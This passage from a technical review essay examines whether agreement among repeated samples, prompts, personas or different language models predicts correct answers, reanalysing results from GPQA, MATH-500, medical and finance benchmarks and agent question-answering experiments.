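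The students may have shared code and did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison of mini and GPT-4.1 on 48 GPQA questions with known versions, one fixed prompt and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average agreement, 0.89 against 0.82, while each model's vote was right 48% of the time. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, too small a difference to mean much with 48 questions. The repeat supports the finding that GPT-4.1 agrees with itself more without being more accurate, but only weakly supports the finding that its agreement is a poorer guide to correctness.

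### Agreement on a position

Some agreement on multiple-choice questions reflects a preference for certain answer positions. Ding measured this in the reordering test mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4.1 mini kept the same most common answer in only 35% of cases. He took 48 GPQA questions, with each letter correct for 12 of them, and drew 50 samples in the original order and in each of two random orders. Option D, the last position, was the most common answer on about 16% of questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 15% for GPT-4.1, while a model with no preference would average 25%. These figures were similar before and after reordering, so the models were avoiding the letter or position rather than the content of option D.

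Reordering also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1's vote from 46% to 39%, a smaller drop than mini's. A tendency to avoid D doesn't easily explain the drops, because D was already the correct letter for a quarter of the questions in the original order. With only 48 questions, chance may explain part of both drops, so the changes in the content of the chosen answers are better evidence that position matters.

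### A small check on Claude

Ding also sampled three of Anthropic's Claude models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Opus 4.7, had an average agreement share of 0.94, but its votes were right 58% of the time, compared with 63% for the mid-sized Sonnet 4.6. When at least 80% of the samples agreed, the answer was wrong 36% of the time for Opus, 20% for Sonnet and 43% for the small Haiku 4.5. The likelihood ratio for Opus is about 1.3.

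Sonnet, Haiku and Opus sometimes gave the same wrong answers as GPT-4.1. Sonnet and GPT-4.1 both answered 46 questions. They were both wrong on 14 of these and chose the same wrong option on 10 (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance, given how often each model chose each letter when wrong. Haiku matched GPT-4.1 on 67% of their shared errors, compared with 31% expected by chance. Opus matched it on 50%, compared with 27%, but with only 12 shared errors, that difference could be due to chance.

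All four models were wrong on six questions. On one of these, the answer key gives B and every model chose D, so the key may be wrong. A mistake like this would make a correct, unanimous answer count as a shared error, and Ding thinks a minority of the questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. He also could not control the temperature of the Claude models or prevent them from reasoning internally. The models scored far below the best current results on GPQA, so the check is weak evidence of how they perform at their best.

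### Knowing when to stop

Agreement is a more reliable guide to when to stop sampling than to whether an answer is correct. In a simulation on the students' data, Ding stopped sampling each question once a consensus had formed. This reduced the average number of samples from 50 to 19.8, and the votes were wrong just as often as with all 50. With mini's written reasoning, the reduction was 82%. It is much easier to predict from the early samples which answer will win than whether that answer is true.

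Ding also used agreement to decide which GPQA questions to pass from a smaller model to a larger one. At best, this got 36% right, compared with 34% for passing on questions at random and 40% for using mini on every question. Passing on the hard questions helped little because GPT-4.1, the last model in the chain, was no more accurate than mini.

On 50 GPQA questions, agreement between mini's answers had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the confidence mini stated in words and 0.19 for the probability it gave to its answer being true. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance.

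### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared a model's greedy answer with 15 more samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5. They counted a wrong greedy answer as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, which they tested by entailment in both directions. If any answer differed, they counted the error as inconsistent.

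They then tried to detect both kinds of error in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using science questions from SciQ and trivia from TriviaQA. For each kind, they mixed the wrong answers with an equal number of right ones. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC across the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Method | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
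|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.81–0.93 | 0.89–0.98 |

The result for semantic entropy follows largely from the definition, since errors that never vary have almost no entropy. The other rows are more informative because the definition still allows a model to give a repeated error a low probability or to reject it when asked. The models did so less often than with inconsistent errors.

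The most accurate method was a probe, a small neural network trained on labelled examples to predict whether an answer is right. Its input is the model's internal activity as it processes the answer. Even the probe worked less well on self-consistent errors, especially when it was trained on one question set and tested on the other. Its AUROC then fell to between 0.69 and 0.79.

In the Qwen2.5 family (3 to 72 billion parameters) and the Llama 3 family (1 to 70 billion), larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about the same number of self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the larger models' errors. For example, if a small model makes 80 inconsistent errors and 20 self-consistent ones, and a larger model makes 20 of each, the share rises from 20% to 50%. The larger model is right more often, but its remaining mistakes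 are harder to catch by resampling.

As a remedy, Tan and colleagues fed the first model's answer into a second model and trained another probe on the second model's activity. They combined the scores of the two probes as

score = (1 − λ) × (score from the first model) + λ × (score from the second model),

with λ chosen on separate validation questions. The second probe improved detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, by 0.015 to 0.10 in AUROC. It needs only one pass through the second model, but also labelled examples and access to the internal activity of the models, which companies don't offer for most commercial ones.

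Much of the benefit can come from using a stronger model. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on Qwen's own activity scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 by itself and 0.879 when combined with Qwen's activity, so Qwen's activity added almost nothing. But a second model can also help without being stronger. A probe on the small Llama 3.2 3B scored only 0.813 by itself, but combining the two models raised the score from Qwen's 0.825 to 0.845.

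Tan and colleagues chose this remedy because different models seemed to repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of the cases where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model could therefore catch many of the first model's errors, although 9.6% may still be more overlap than chance would produce.

### Harm on most questions, gain on average

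Voting can lower the chance of a correct answer on most questions and still raise average accuracy. Bahuguna drew 64 samples for every GPQA Diamond question from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. A vote over the 64 samples was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

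Voting can raise average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. For example, on six of ten questions, a model might give the right answer 20% of the time but give one particular wrong answer more often, so a vote over many samples is almost never right. On the other four, it might give the right answer 60% of the time, so the vote is almost always right. Voting then lowers accuracy by about 20 points on each of the six questions and raises it by about 40 on each of the four. Average accuracy rises from (6 × 0.2 + 4 × 0.6)/10 = 36% to about 40%. In Bahuguna's data, the largest loss on any question was 47 points and the largest gain was 70.

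The number of harmed questions overstates the effect on users, because a question counts as harmed even if voting only lowers the model's accuracy on it from 5% to 0%, which a user would hardly notice. A high count is also expected on a test where the models' votes were wrong about two thirds of the time. Bahuguna predicted that at least a third of the questions would be harmed, and confirmed this on 151 questions set aside for the purpose.

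Accuracy at high agreement matters more to someone who relies on agreement. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the vote was right on 52.5% of questions, compared with 30% of the others. High agreement was 1.9 times as likely when the vote was right as when it was wrong, close to the ratio for GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning. Llama's vote was right on 28.6% of questions with high agreement and 32% of the others. Only 35 questions had high agreement, so we can't conclude that agreement made an answer more likely to be wrong, but it evidently wasn't a good sign of a correct answer. Llama's single answers were only slightly more accurate than guessing.

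Bahuguna also tried voting over all 64 samples only when fewer than 75% of the first eight agreed. Like Ding's early stopping, this left accuracy almost unchanged, and it used 37% fewer samples for Qwen and 29% fewer for Llama. The probability of the answer letter was no help in deciding which samples to trust either. In the median Qwen sample that disagreed with the winning answer, the chosen letter was still at least 780 million times as likely as the next most likely letter.

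Wrong answers also win votes on easier questions. *MATH-500* problems are mostly easier than GPQA questions for current models, but *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that a wrong answer beat the right one in a nine-sample vote on 28.4% of *MATH-500* problems for GPT-4.1 mini and 27.2% for Qwen2.5-7B.

### Consistent models and medical mistakes

The most consistent model in Ding's data was not the most accurate, so choosing a model for its consistency would be risky. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) finds a similar problem with another kind of consistency. It tests whether a model that is asked to produce something with a certain property will judge, in a separate call, that the result has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and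 then answers it. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch and later denied that the line had all of them.

They gave 12 such tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and adjusted the scores so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They then measured how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, such as leaving out a safety warning. More consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after adjustment for their accuracy on ordinary medical questions. The estimated coefficient was 1.116, so a model that scores 0.2 higher than another for consistency has about e^(0.2 × 1.116) = 1.25 times the odds of repeating a mistake.

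This link between consistency and mistakes is between models, so it doesn't mean that a given answer is more likely to be wrong when the model is consistent about it. Mancoridis and Hitzig split the data by medical concept, such as triage, and compared each model only with itself. The coefficient fell to 0.147, with a standard error of 0.334, so a model was not clearly more prone to mistakes on the concepts it handled more consistently. With ten models, the link could easily reflect something else that they differ in.

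A tendency to approve may explain the link. A model that accepts whatever it has written will look consistent in many of these tests, and may also accept incomplete medical advice. The link became much weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig left out one test, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. They acknowledge that they have not fully separated consistency from a tendency to approve.

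### Audits of newer models

Ding's main data come from models released in 2025, and Bahuguna's from models with at most 8 billion parameters. None of these models is close to the strongest now. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026; not the Zhang group that reanalysed Ding's data) tested two newer models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions. Three of the four question sets are multiple choice, and the fourth, FinQA, requires calculating numbers from financial tables.

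The researchers changed each question in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options, and wrote three versions for each kind of change. For each kind, a model answered the original question and the three new versions. The researchers used entropy to score the agreement among these four answers from 0 to 1, and counted a score of at least 0.8 as high.

| Agreement | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
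|---|---|---|---|
| High | 19,579 | 1,213 | 94.2% |
| Low | 1,577 | 801 | 66.3% |

The models were right 91.3% of the time overall, so high agreement raised the chance of a right answer by only about three percentage points. It occurred with 92.5% of the right answers and 60.2% of the wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which is within the range for the GPT-4.1 models. Low agreement was much stronger evidence. It was 5.3 times as likely with a wrong answer as with a right one, and it reduced the odds of being right from 10.5:1 to 2:1. Since answers from models this accurate usually agree, disagreement is a good reason to check them.

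Accepting only the answers with high agreement would cut the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but the accepted answers would still contain 60% of all the errors. These figures are less precise than one would expect from the large counts, because the same 800 questions appear many times.

Zhang and colleagues emphasize that 77.7% of the high-agreement errors were identical in every version, and that raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 barely reduced the number of these errors. Both results are partly due to the scoring. If three of four answers match, the score is 0.59, so any threshold above that requires all four to match. There were 271 high-agreement errors that were not identical, which is also the number of high-agreement errors from FinQA. Probably all the multiple-choice errors were identical, and only FinQA's numbers differed slightly in how the models wrote them. The errors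 are still real, but the small drop at higher thresholds does not show that they are especially persistent.

In this study, an open answer format did not protect against repeated errors. Agreement was high for 83% of the errors on FinQA, compared with 48% to 60% on the multiple-choice sets. Wrong numbers can vary more than wrong options, but not if a model reads the same wrong row of a table each time. The two models also shared 159 high-agreement errors, about 3.5 times as many as would be expected if they failed independently, although part of that excess would arise because some questions are harder than others.

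### When agreement deserves more trust

Agreement is more trustworthy on the kinds of questions that the model usually gets right. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, drew eight samples per question from Qwen3-8B. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight samples agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of these unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level medical questions, where accuracy was little better than guessing, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Accepting every unanimous answer would be tolerable for some purposes on MedQA but useless on the expert-level set.

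The samples must also be able to disagree, and must do so when the model is unsure. Mathematics problems with open answers often meet this condition. On MATH-500, Althoubi found that the agreement share had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for the two Qwen3 models, with reasoning on or off, well above most results on GPQA. These models were right on most of the problems, and their wrong answers matched each other less often than on multiple-choice questions. A model like GPT-4.1 fails the condition even if the format allows disagreement, because its samples agree on most questions whether or not it is right.

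An answer is also more likely to be correct if it survives an attempt to refute it. Wang and colleagues retrieved documents that might contradict each unanimous answer and asked the model to answer again after reading them. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. A change of answer was therefore a useful warning, but the model kept most of its wrong answers.

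Because the likelihood ratio can change with the subject, Zhang and colleagues recommend using a small labelled sample to measure how often high-agreement answers are wrong before relying on agreement. If the first 59 unanimous answers are all correct, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of unanimous answers to similar questions are wrong, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If one of the 59 is wrong, we need a larger sample to support the same claim.

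## Whether varied viewpoints reveal more than repeated sampling

New viewpoints can expose mistakes that repeated samples share, but asking ten times instead of once already helps, even with the same prompt. To find out what the viewpoints add, researchers have to compare them with the same amount of repeated sampling.

### Equal cost and two separate scores

Methods that use more calls or longer answers than their baseline have an unfair advantage. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) notes that one chain of reasoning might take 300 tokens, three rounds of self-criticism 1,600, and a debate between three copies of a model 2,500. The study compared seven such methods with a plurality vote over ordinary samples that used the same number of tokens. In 28 comparisons across two small models and two benchmarks, no method beat repeated sampling, and six results were significantly worse.

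The baseline should also use the best single prompt. If one of four prompts is much better than the rest, a mixture of all four can beat the average score of the four and still do worse than the best one alone. Researchers need to choose that prompt on separate questions, because the prompt that scores highest on the test questions probably does so partly by luck. They also need several runs, since a score can change by a few points from random sampling alone.

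Accuracy and error detection need separate scores because a new viewpoint can improve one and harm the other. Suppose that prompt A answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same answer to the same question, so repeated sampling reveals none of its 20 errors. Prompt B gets 60 of those 80 questions right and corrects 10 of A's errors, but gives A's wrong answer on the other 10. The two prompts disagree on 30 questions, which include half of A's errors. When they agree, they are right on 60 of 70 questions, or 86%, so their agreement is better evidence than A's answer alone. But if we settle each disagreement by picking one of the two answers at random, we get 60 + 15 = 75 right answers on average, five fewer than A gets alone.

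### Four solution methods on olympiad problems

Nitarach (*Model Capability Dominates*, 2026) tested prompts with different solution methods in a competition of 50 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The rules allowed one graphics processor and five hours. The model gpt-oss-120b made up to eight attempts at each problem at a temperature of 1, and could write and run Python code. The software stopped early if four attempts agreed. The final vote gave more weight to attempts in which the model's token predictions were less uncertain.

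In the baseline, every attempt used the same prompt, which told the model to explore, plan and verify step by step. Three other prompts told it to start with small cases and look for a pattern, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and apply a standard technique. Nitarach mixed the four prompts in three proportions and also ran each new prompt on its own.

| Prompts for the eight attempts | Problems solved, out of 50 |
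|---|---|
| Original only | 39.3 (mean of 21 runs) |
| 5 original, 1 small cases, 1 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 |
| 2 of each | 38 |
| Small cases only | 37 |
| Backwards only | 39 |
| Classify only | 36 |

The data don't support Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity steadily lowers the score. The baseline runs had a standard deviation of 1.7 problems, and all three mixtures are within that distance of the baseline's mean. The three mixtures also average 39.3. Each mixture was run only once, and a single run can be misleading. With a prompt telling it to write code first, the model solved 41 problems in the first run, then 38 and 34 in the next two. If the mixtures vary as much as the baseline, a single run could easily hide a true gain or loss of three problems. The experiment therefore found neither a detectable gain nor a steady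 harm from mixing prompts.

Nitarach also ran the equal mixture at a temperature of 0.5, where repeated samples vary less and different prompts should matter more. The mixture solved 36 problems, and the original prompt solved 38 at the same temperature. These are again single runs, and chance would often produce a difference of two problems. The choice of model had a much clearer effect, as the smaller gpt-oss-20b solved an average of only 31.0 problems over three runs with the same eight attempts.

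### A correlation that doesn't depend on the data

Nitarach's explanation is that the attempts already made nearly independent errors, which would leave different prompts nothing to improve. The evidence for this is an estimate of the correlation between attempts at the same problem. If v of N attempts are right, and p = v/N, the estimate is

ρ = [v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p²] / [p(1 − p)].

The first term is the share of pairs in which both attempts are right, and p² is the share expected if the attempts are independent. However, p comes from the same N attempts. Replacing v with Np, we get

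v(v − 1)/(N(N − 1)) − p² = p(Np − 1)/(N − 1) − p² = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1),

ρ = −1/(N − 1).

The estimate therefore depends only on the number of attempts. It is −0.143 for eight attempts, −0.067 for 16 and −0.5 for three, as Nitarach reports. The paper's other estimates fit the same formula.

The result is negative because if four of eight attempts are right and we set one of those aside, only three of the other seven are right, which is less than half. This is true whether the four wrong attempts produced four different answers or the same answer four times, so the estimate can't support Nitarach's claim that the wrong answers were scattered.

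The scores are still valid, but we don't know why the mixtures failed to raise them. The scores had room to rise, since the competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b included at least one right answer on about 45 of the 50 problems. It would be more useful to know whether the four prompts' most common answers differed on the problems that the baseline got wrong. Nitarach also did not test whether disagreement between the prompts predicted wrong answers. Like prompt B, a mixture could predict wrong answers well without raising the score.

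### Prompts that look for different mistakes

Varied prompts were more successful at checking proofs, where each prompt can direct the model to a different kind of mistake. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had models judge proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had already graded. Their method makes 12 calls per proof. Five use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven use prompts for specific checks, such as whether each step follows or whether the proof applies its theorems correctly. The method accepts a proof if at least eight of the 12 verdicts are favourable.

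On one set of proofs, the method raised the balanced accuracy of the open model Qwen3.5-35B from 75.5% with one call to 85.2% with 12. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on correct proofs and on flawed ones. The varied prompts also beat the best single prompt repeated 12 times, in both accuracy and stability, which is some of the best evidence for varying a prompt. However, Naik and colleagues had another model search for good prompts using proofs with known grades, so untested prompts may not work as well. The search used only gpt-oss-120b to judge the proofs, but the resulting prompts also helped the other three open models in the study.

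An earlier round of the search shows how changing the task can help. Models sometimes accepted a flawed proof because they filled in the missing argument themselves. One prompt made use of this by telling the model to repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was more than trivial. But prompts designed to find errors can also reject correct proofs, and some from that round rejected up to 37% of them.

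Rewording a question seems to help less. *Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) describes a method that adds rewording to semantic entropy. In tests of the separate steps, the rewording brought only modest gains. Most of the improvement, up to 16% in AUROC, came from a better way of grouping the answers.

### Personas and roles

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, gave 31 personas to three open models and asked which of two stories was more similar to a third. Eighteen personas were practitioners with a particular way of reading, such as a literary critic or a psychologist. The other 13 were lay people, including a tour guide, a nurse and a pirate. On 200 development questions, a vote across all 93 combinations of persona and model was right 75.8% of the time.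 The best persona, the tour guide, averaged 67.7% across the three models.

Much of this gap comes from differences between the models. The tour guide's average includes a score of 57.6% with gpt-oss-20b, by far the weakest of the three models. With the strongest model, Gemma 3 27B, personas averaged 71.9%, and a vote over all 31 personas scored 74.5%, the same as the best single persona. Adding the votes from the other two models raised the score by another 1.3 points. Even the gain from 71.9% to 74.5% may not be due to the personas, because Upravitelev and colleagues did not compare the vote with 31 samples of one plain prompt.

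The practitioners resemble prompt B. They were individually a little less accurate than the lay people (71.0% versus 71.7%), but their errors were less correlated (0.388 versus 0.461), and their vote was slightly more accurate (76.0% versus 75.3%). However, 0.7 points on 200 questions is only one or two questions, and with Gemma alone, the lay people's vote was more accurate.

Choosing the best personas did not help either. Upravitelev and colleagues searched for the best group of eight persona-model combinations, and it scored 82.0% on the development questions. On 400 new questions, the group scored 70.5%, one question better than the full vote's 70.25%.

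When each persona answered every question ten times, the share of its answers that agreed had a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy, compared with 0.10 for the models' stated confidence. This supports repeated sampling over stated confidence, but it does not test whether disagreement between personas is a better warning of error. That disagreement would be hard to interpret on this task because human judges often disagreed about the same stories, so two personas could reasonably give different answers.

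Roles have had mixed effects on other questions too. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025; not the Wang groups cited earlier) compared a role-playing prompt with a plain instruction to reason step by step, using three small reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows how the role-playing prompt changed accuracy, in percentage points.

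| Questions | Right answer depends on the role | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA (opinions) | Yes | +9.1 | +6.5 | +13.1 |
| CALI (inferences that depend on culture) | Yes | +2.4 | +1.9 | −7.6 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | No | +11.2 | −6.5 | +6.2 |
| ETHICS (moral dilemmas) | No | −1.0 | +1.8 | +3.5 |
| CSQA (common sense) | No | −8.0 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | No | +5.2 | −1.5 | +5.9 |

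The opinion questions were the only set on which all three models improved. A role may help there because it establishes whose opinion is wanted, which makes the question more specific but does not check the answer. On most of the other sets, the same prompt change helped one model and harmed another.

Wang and colleagues also trained models to reason from several roles within one response. Accuracy rose by an average of 14.1% on the kinds of questions used in training and 7.6% on others. Part of the training rewarded varied reasoning, but the 7B model did about as well on average without this reward. These are scores for single responses from retrained models, so we can't tell from them whether answers from several roles are better than an equal number of ordinary samples.

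### Votes among different models

Using a different model changes more than a prompt can, because the new model has its own parameters and usually its own training data. But models often make the same mistakes, as Ding found when comparing Claude with GPT-4.1. Kim, Garg and colleagues studied this on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On HuggingFace, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two wrong samples from a single Qwen3 model matched 61% to 77% of the time on GPQA Diamond, which has four options, like Helm. The questions differ, but two models' errors can evidently be almost as similar as those of two samples from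 one model.

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, had the same architecture, or were more accurate. Kim and colleagues estimate that, on Helm, two models from different companies match on about 74% of their shared errors if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, and on about 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate. Two strong models may therefore be less independent than two weak ones.

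Shared errors limit what a vote can achieve. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The most common answer was right 84.3% of the time, but Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right 90.5%. The vote was still almost ten points better than the average model, and only four of the 15 models beat it. A vote is therefore a reasonable choice only for someone who doesn't know which model is best.

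At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but 15 independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't show that the models collectively know the answers, as Manrique and colleagues conclude. They also conclude that no way of combining the models' answers can recover the right ones without outside help. That doesn't follow either, because they tested only an equal vote, which included models with accuracies as low as 57.7%.

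The Colombian result is not unusual. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) examined every possible group of three models from pools of 20 to 30. (This is not the Kim who studied correlated errors.) The vote beat the group's best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining information from several documents. Part of the best member's advantage was luck, because Kim chose it using the same questions on which it was compared with the vote. When Kim chose it on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, the vote won in 16%, 13% and 3% of groups.

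In a group of three, a majority vote can only improve on the best member when that member is wrong and both others are right. It does harm when the best member is right and both others are wrong. The vote's gain is therefore

gain = P(best wrong, others right) − P(best right, others wrong).

If a vote among three models corrects the best model on 4% of questions and overrules its right answer on 11%, the vote scores seven percentage points lower than that model alone. In Kim's data, votes overruled the best model's right answers on average 2.7 to 3.9 times as often as they corrected its wrong ones. This ratio should be lower when the three models have similar accuracy.

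A group of models can also look diverse because its members are weak. One measure of diversity is the share of questions on which at least one of two models is wrong. This equals the sum of their error rates minus the share that both get wrong, so it tends to rise when either model gets worse. Kim found that this measure correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with the models' average error rate. He recommends comparing models of similar ability on separate questions and checking that the group's vote beats its best single model.

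*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (2026) compares votes pooled from several policies (systems that generate answers) with the same number of votes from the best single policy. On geometry problems with nine votes each, the 95% interval for the gain from pooling ran from −1.3 to +3.5 percentage points, so the result is compatible with a small loss or a useful gain.

Better ways of combining the answers may achieve more. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for probabilities on prediction-market questions. He used 160 questions with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each model. On 94 later questions, the weighted forecasts had a lower (better) Brier score than any single model, the mean or the median. Unlike a plain vote, this method requires questions with known answers.

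Models can also discuss their answers with each other. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), groups of three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google estimated the number of disks in a jar from photographs, then exchanged short messages until they agreed on a number. The agreed estimate had an average squared error of 0.164 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.195 for the average of the three initial estimates. Groups of three copies of one model followed the same procedure but did not benefit from discussion. This is good evidence that different models contribute something that repetition does not. However, the models saw each other's answers, so their final agreement is not independent confirmation.

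### Using other models to detect errors

The case for using other models is stronger when the aim is to detect errors. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five models. The five models came from different companies and had 7 to 9 billion parameters each, so the two methods used similar amounts of compute.

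The baseline measures a model's uncertainty as 1 minus the average similarity between its own answers. The alternative uses 1 minus the average similarity between its answers and those of all five models, including itself. Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital every time. Its own answers match, so the baseline gives an uncertainty of 0. If one other model also says Sydney and the remaining three say Canberra, the model matches two of the five, and the alternative gives 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. If all five say Sydney, both measures are 0 and the error goes unnoticed. But if the model says Canberra and the other four say Sydney, the alternative gives 0.8 even though the model is right.

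Averaged over the five models, the alternative had a higher AUROC than the baseline on every task. The largest gains, 0.13 to 0.15, were on questions that combine several documents, questions within a conversation, and translation from German. Gains were smaller on school mathematics and common misconceptions. In a separate test on short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

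The method also caught some of the errors repeated sampling misses. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest uncertainty under the baseline, wrong answers differed more from the other models' answers than right ones did. A stronger second model helped more, but even one less than half the size of the first improved error detection, so the benefit does not come only from consulting a better model.

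Comparing models works best when their right answers match and their wrong answers differ. It works poorly for summaries, because two good summaries of the same article can be quite different. It also fails when the models share a mistake. Hamidieh and colleagues tested only models that are now old. More accurate models tend to share more errors, so the gains may be smaller with current ones.

### Which variation suits which aim

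The evidence for each kind of variation depends on whether the aim is to give better answers or to find wrong ones.

| Variation | Raising accuracy | Detecting errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | No clear evidence of a gain | Modest gains |
| Solution methods | No detectable gain on olympiad problems | Not tested by Nitarach |
| Personas and roles | Mixed results, without a comparison at equal numbers of samples | No direct test of disagreement between roles |
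| Prompts for particular kinds of mistakes | Not tested on problem solving | Better than equal repetition for checking proofs, with carefully selected prompts |
| Programs, specifications and tests | Gains in code generation, at the cost of extra output | Can expose faults when the task description is clear |
| Other models | A plain vote rarely beats the best model, but learned weights or discussion can help | Better than equal repetition, especially when there is one right answer |

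## What to do when the answers disagree

A plurality vote gives the user the most common answer without showing how large its lead was. The disagreement can be more useful, because a system can respond to it by withholding its answer, having the model re-examine the disputed point, or checking the answers against something outside the model. Researchers have also trained models to agree with their own most common answer. This removes the disagreement, but the answer can still be wrong.

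### Answering only when the runs agree

Abstention means withholding an answer when confidence is low. It reduces coverage, the share of questions the system answers. If a system answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 54 right, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy on those questions is 90%. Accuracy means little without coverage, since a system could score 100% by answering only one easy question.

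Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, compared abstention with voting for agents, models that work through a task in several steps and use tools. The agents answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, each requiring information from two of ten paragraphs. An agent could search for titles, open a paragraph or finish with an answer. Four models made ten separate runs per question. To simulate the two methods, Mehta repeatedly drew three of the ten runs and either took a vote or answered only if all three agreed.

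| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy of a vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting added at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed added 6 to 14 points for every model except Gemini, but it also withheld some correct answers. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 would answer about 55 and get 7 of them wrong. Abstaining on the other 45 would avoid about 13 wrong answers that voting would have given, but would also give up about 31 right ones. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a right one does good, or if someone else can answer the withheld questions.

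Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to early wrong actions, which commit an agent to the wrong path. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and two films have the same title. An agent that opens the page for the wrong film can do everything else correctly and still name the wrong city. If only one of three runs makes this mistake, the vote corrects it. But if the search tool lists the wrong film first, most runs may open that page, and the wrong city wins the vote. The stricter rule still withholds the answer as long as one run finds the right film, because the three answers do not all match. Mehta did not test this explanation by changing the early actions. With Llama, however, accuracy was 72% on questions where the runs had diverged by the second step and 86% on the others, so the early steps seem to matter.

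Agreement between Gemini's answers barely predicted whether they were right. The vote was right on 73% of the questions that the rule answered and about 70% of those it withheld. Mehta attributes this to tasks on which Gemini was consistently wrong, but GPT-5 had the same share of such tasks, 9%. Gemini's actions were a much better predictor. It was right on 86.5% of the questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41.2% of those where they followed at least four. Gemini therefore seems to have often reached the same wrong answer by different routes, which comparing final answers can't detect.

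Software can apply the rule without labelled examples, which Mehta presents as an advantage. But without such examples, nobody could have known that the rule would work for GPT-5 and fail for Gemini.

### Having the model look again

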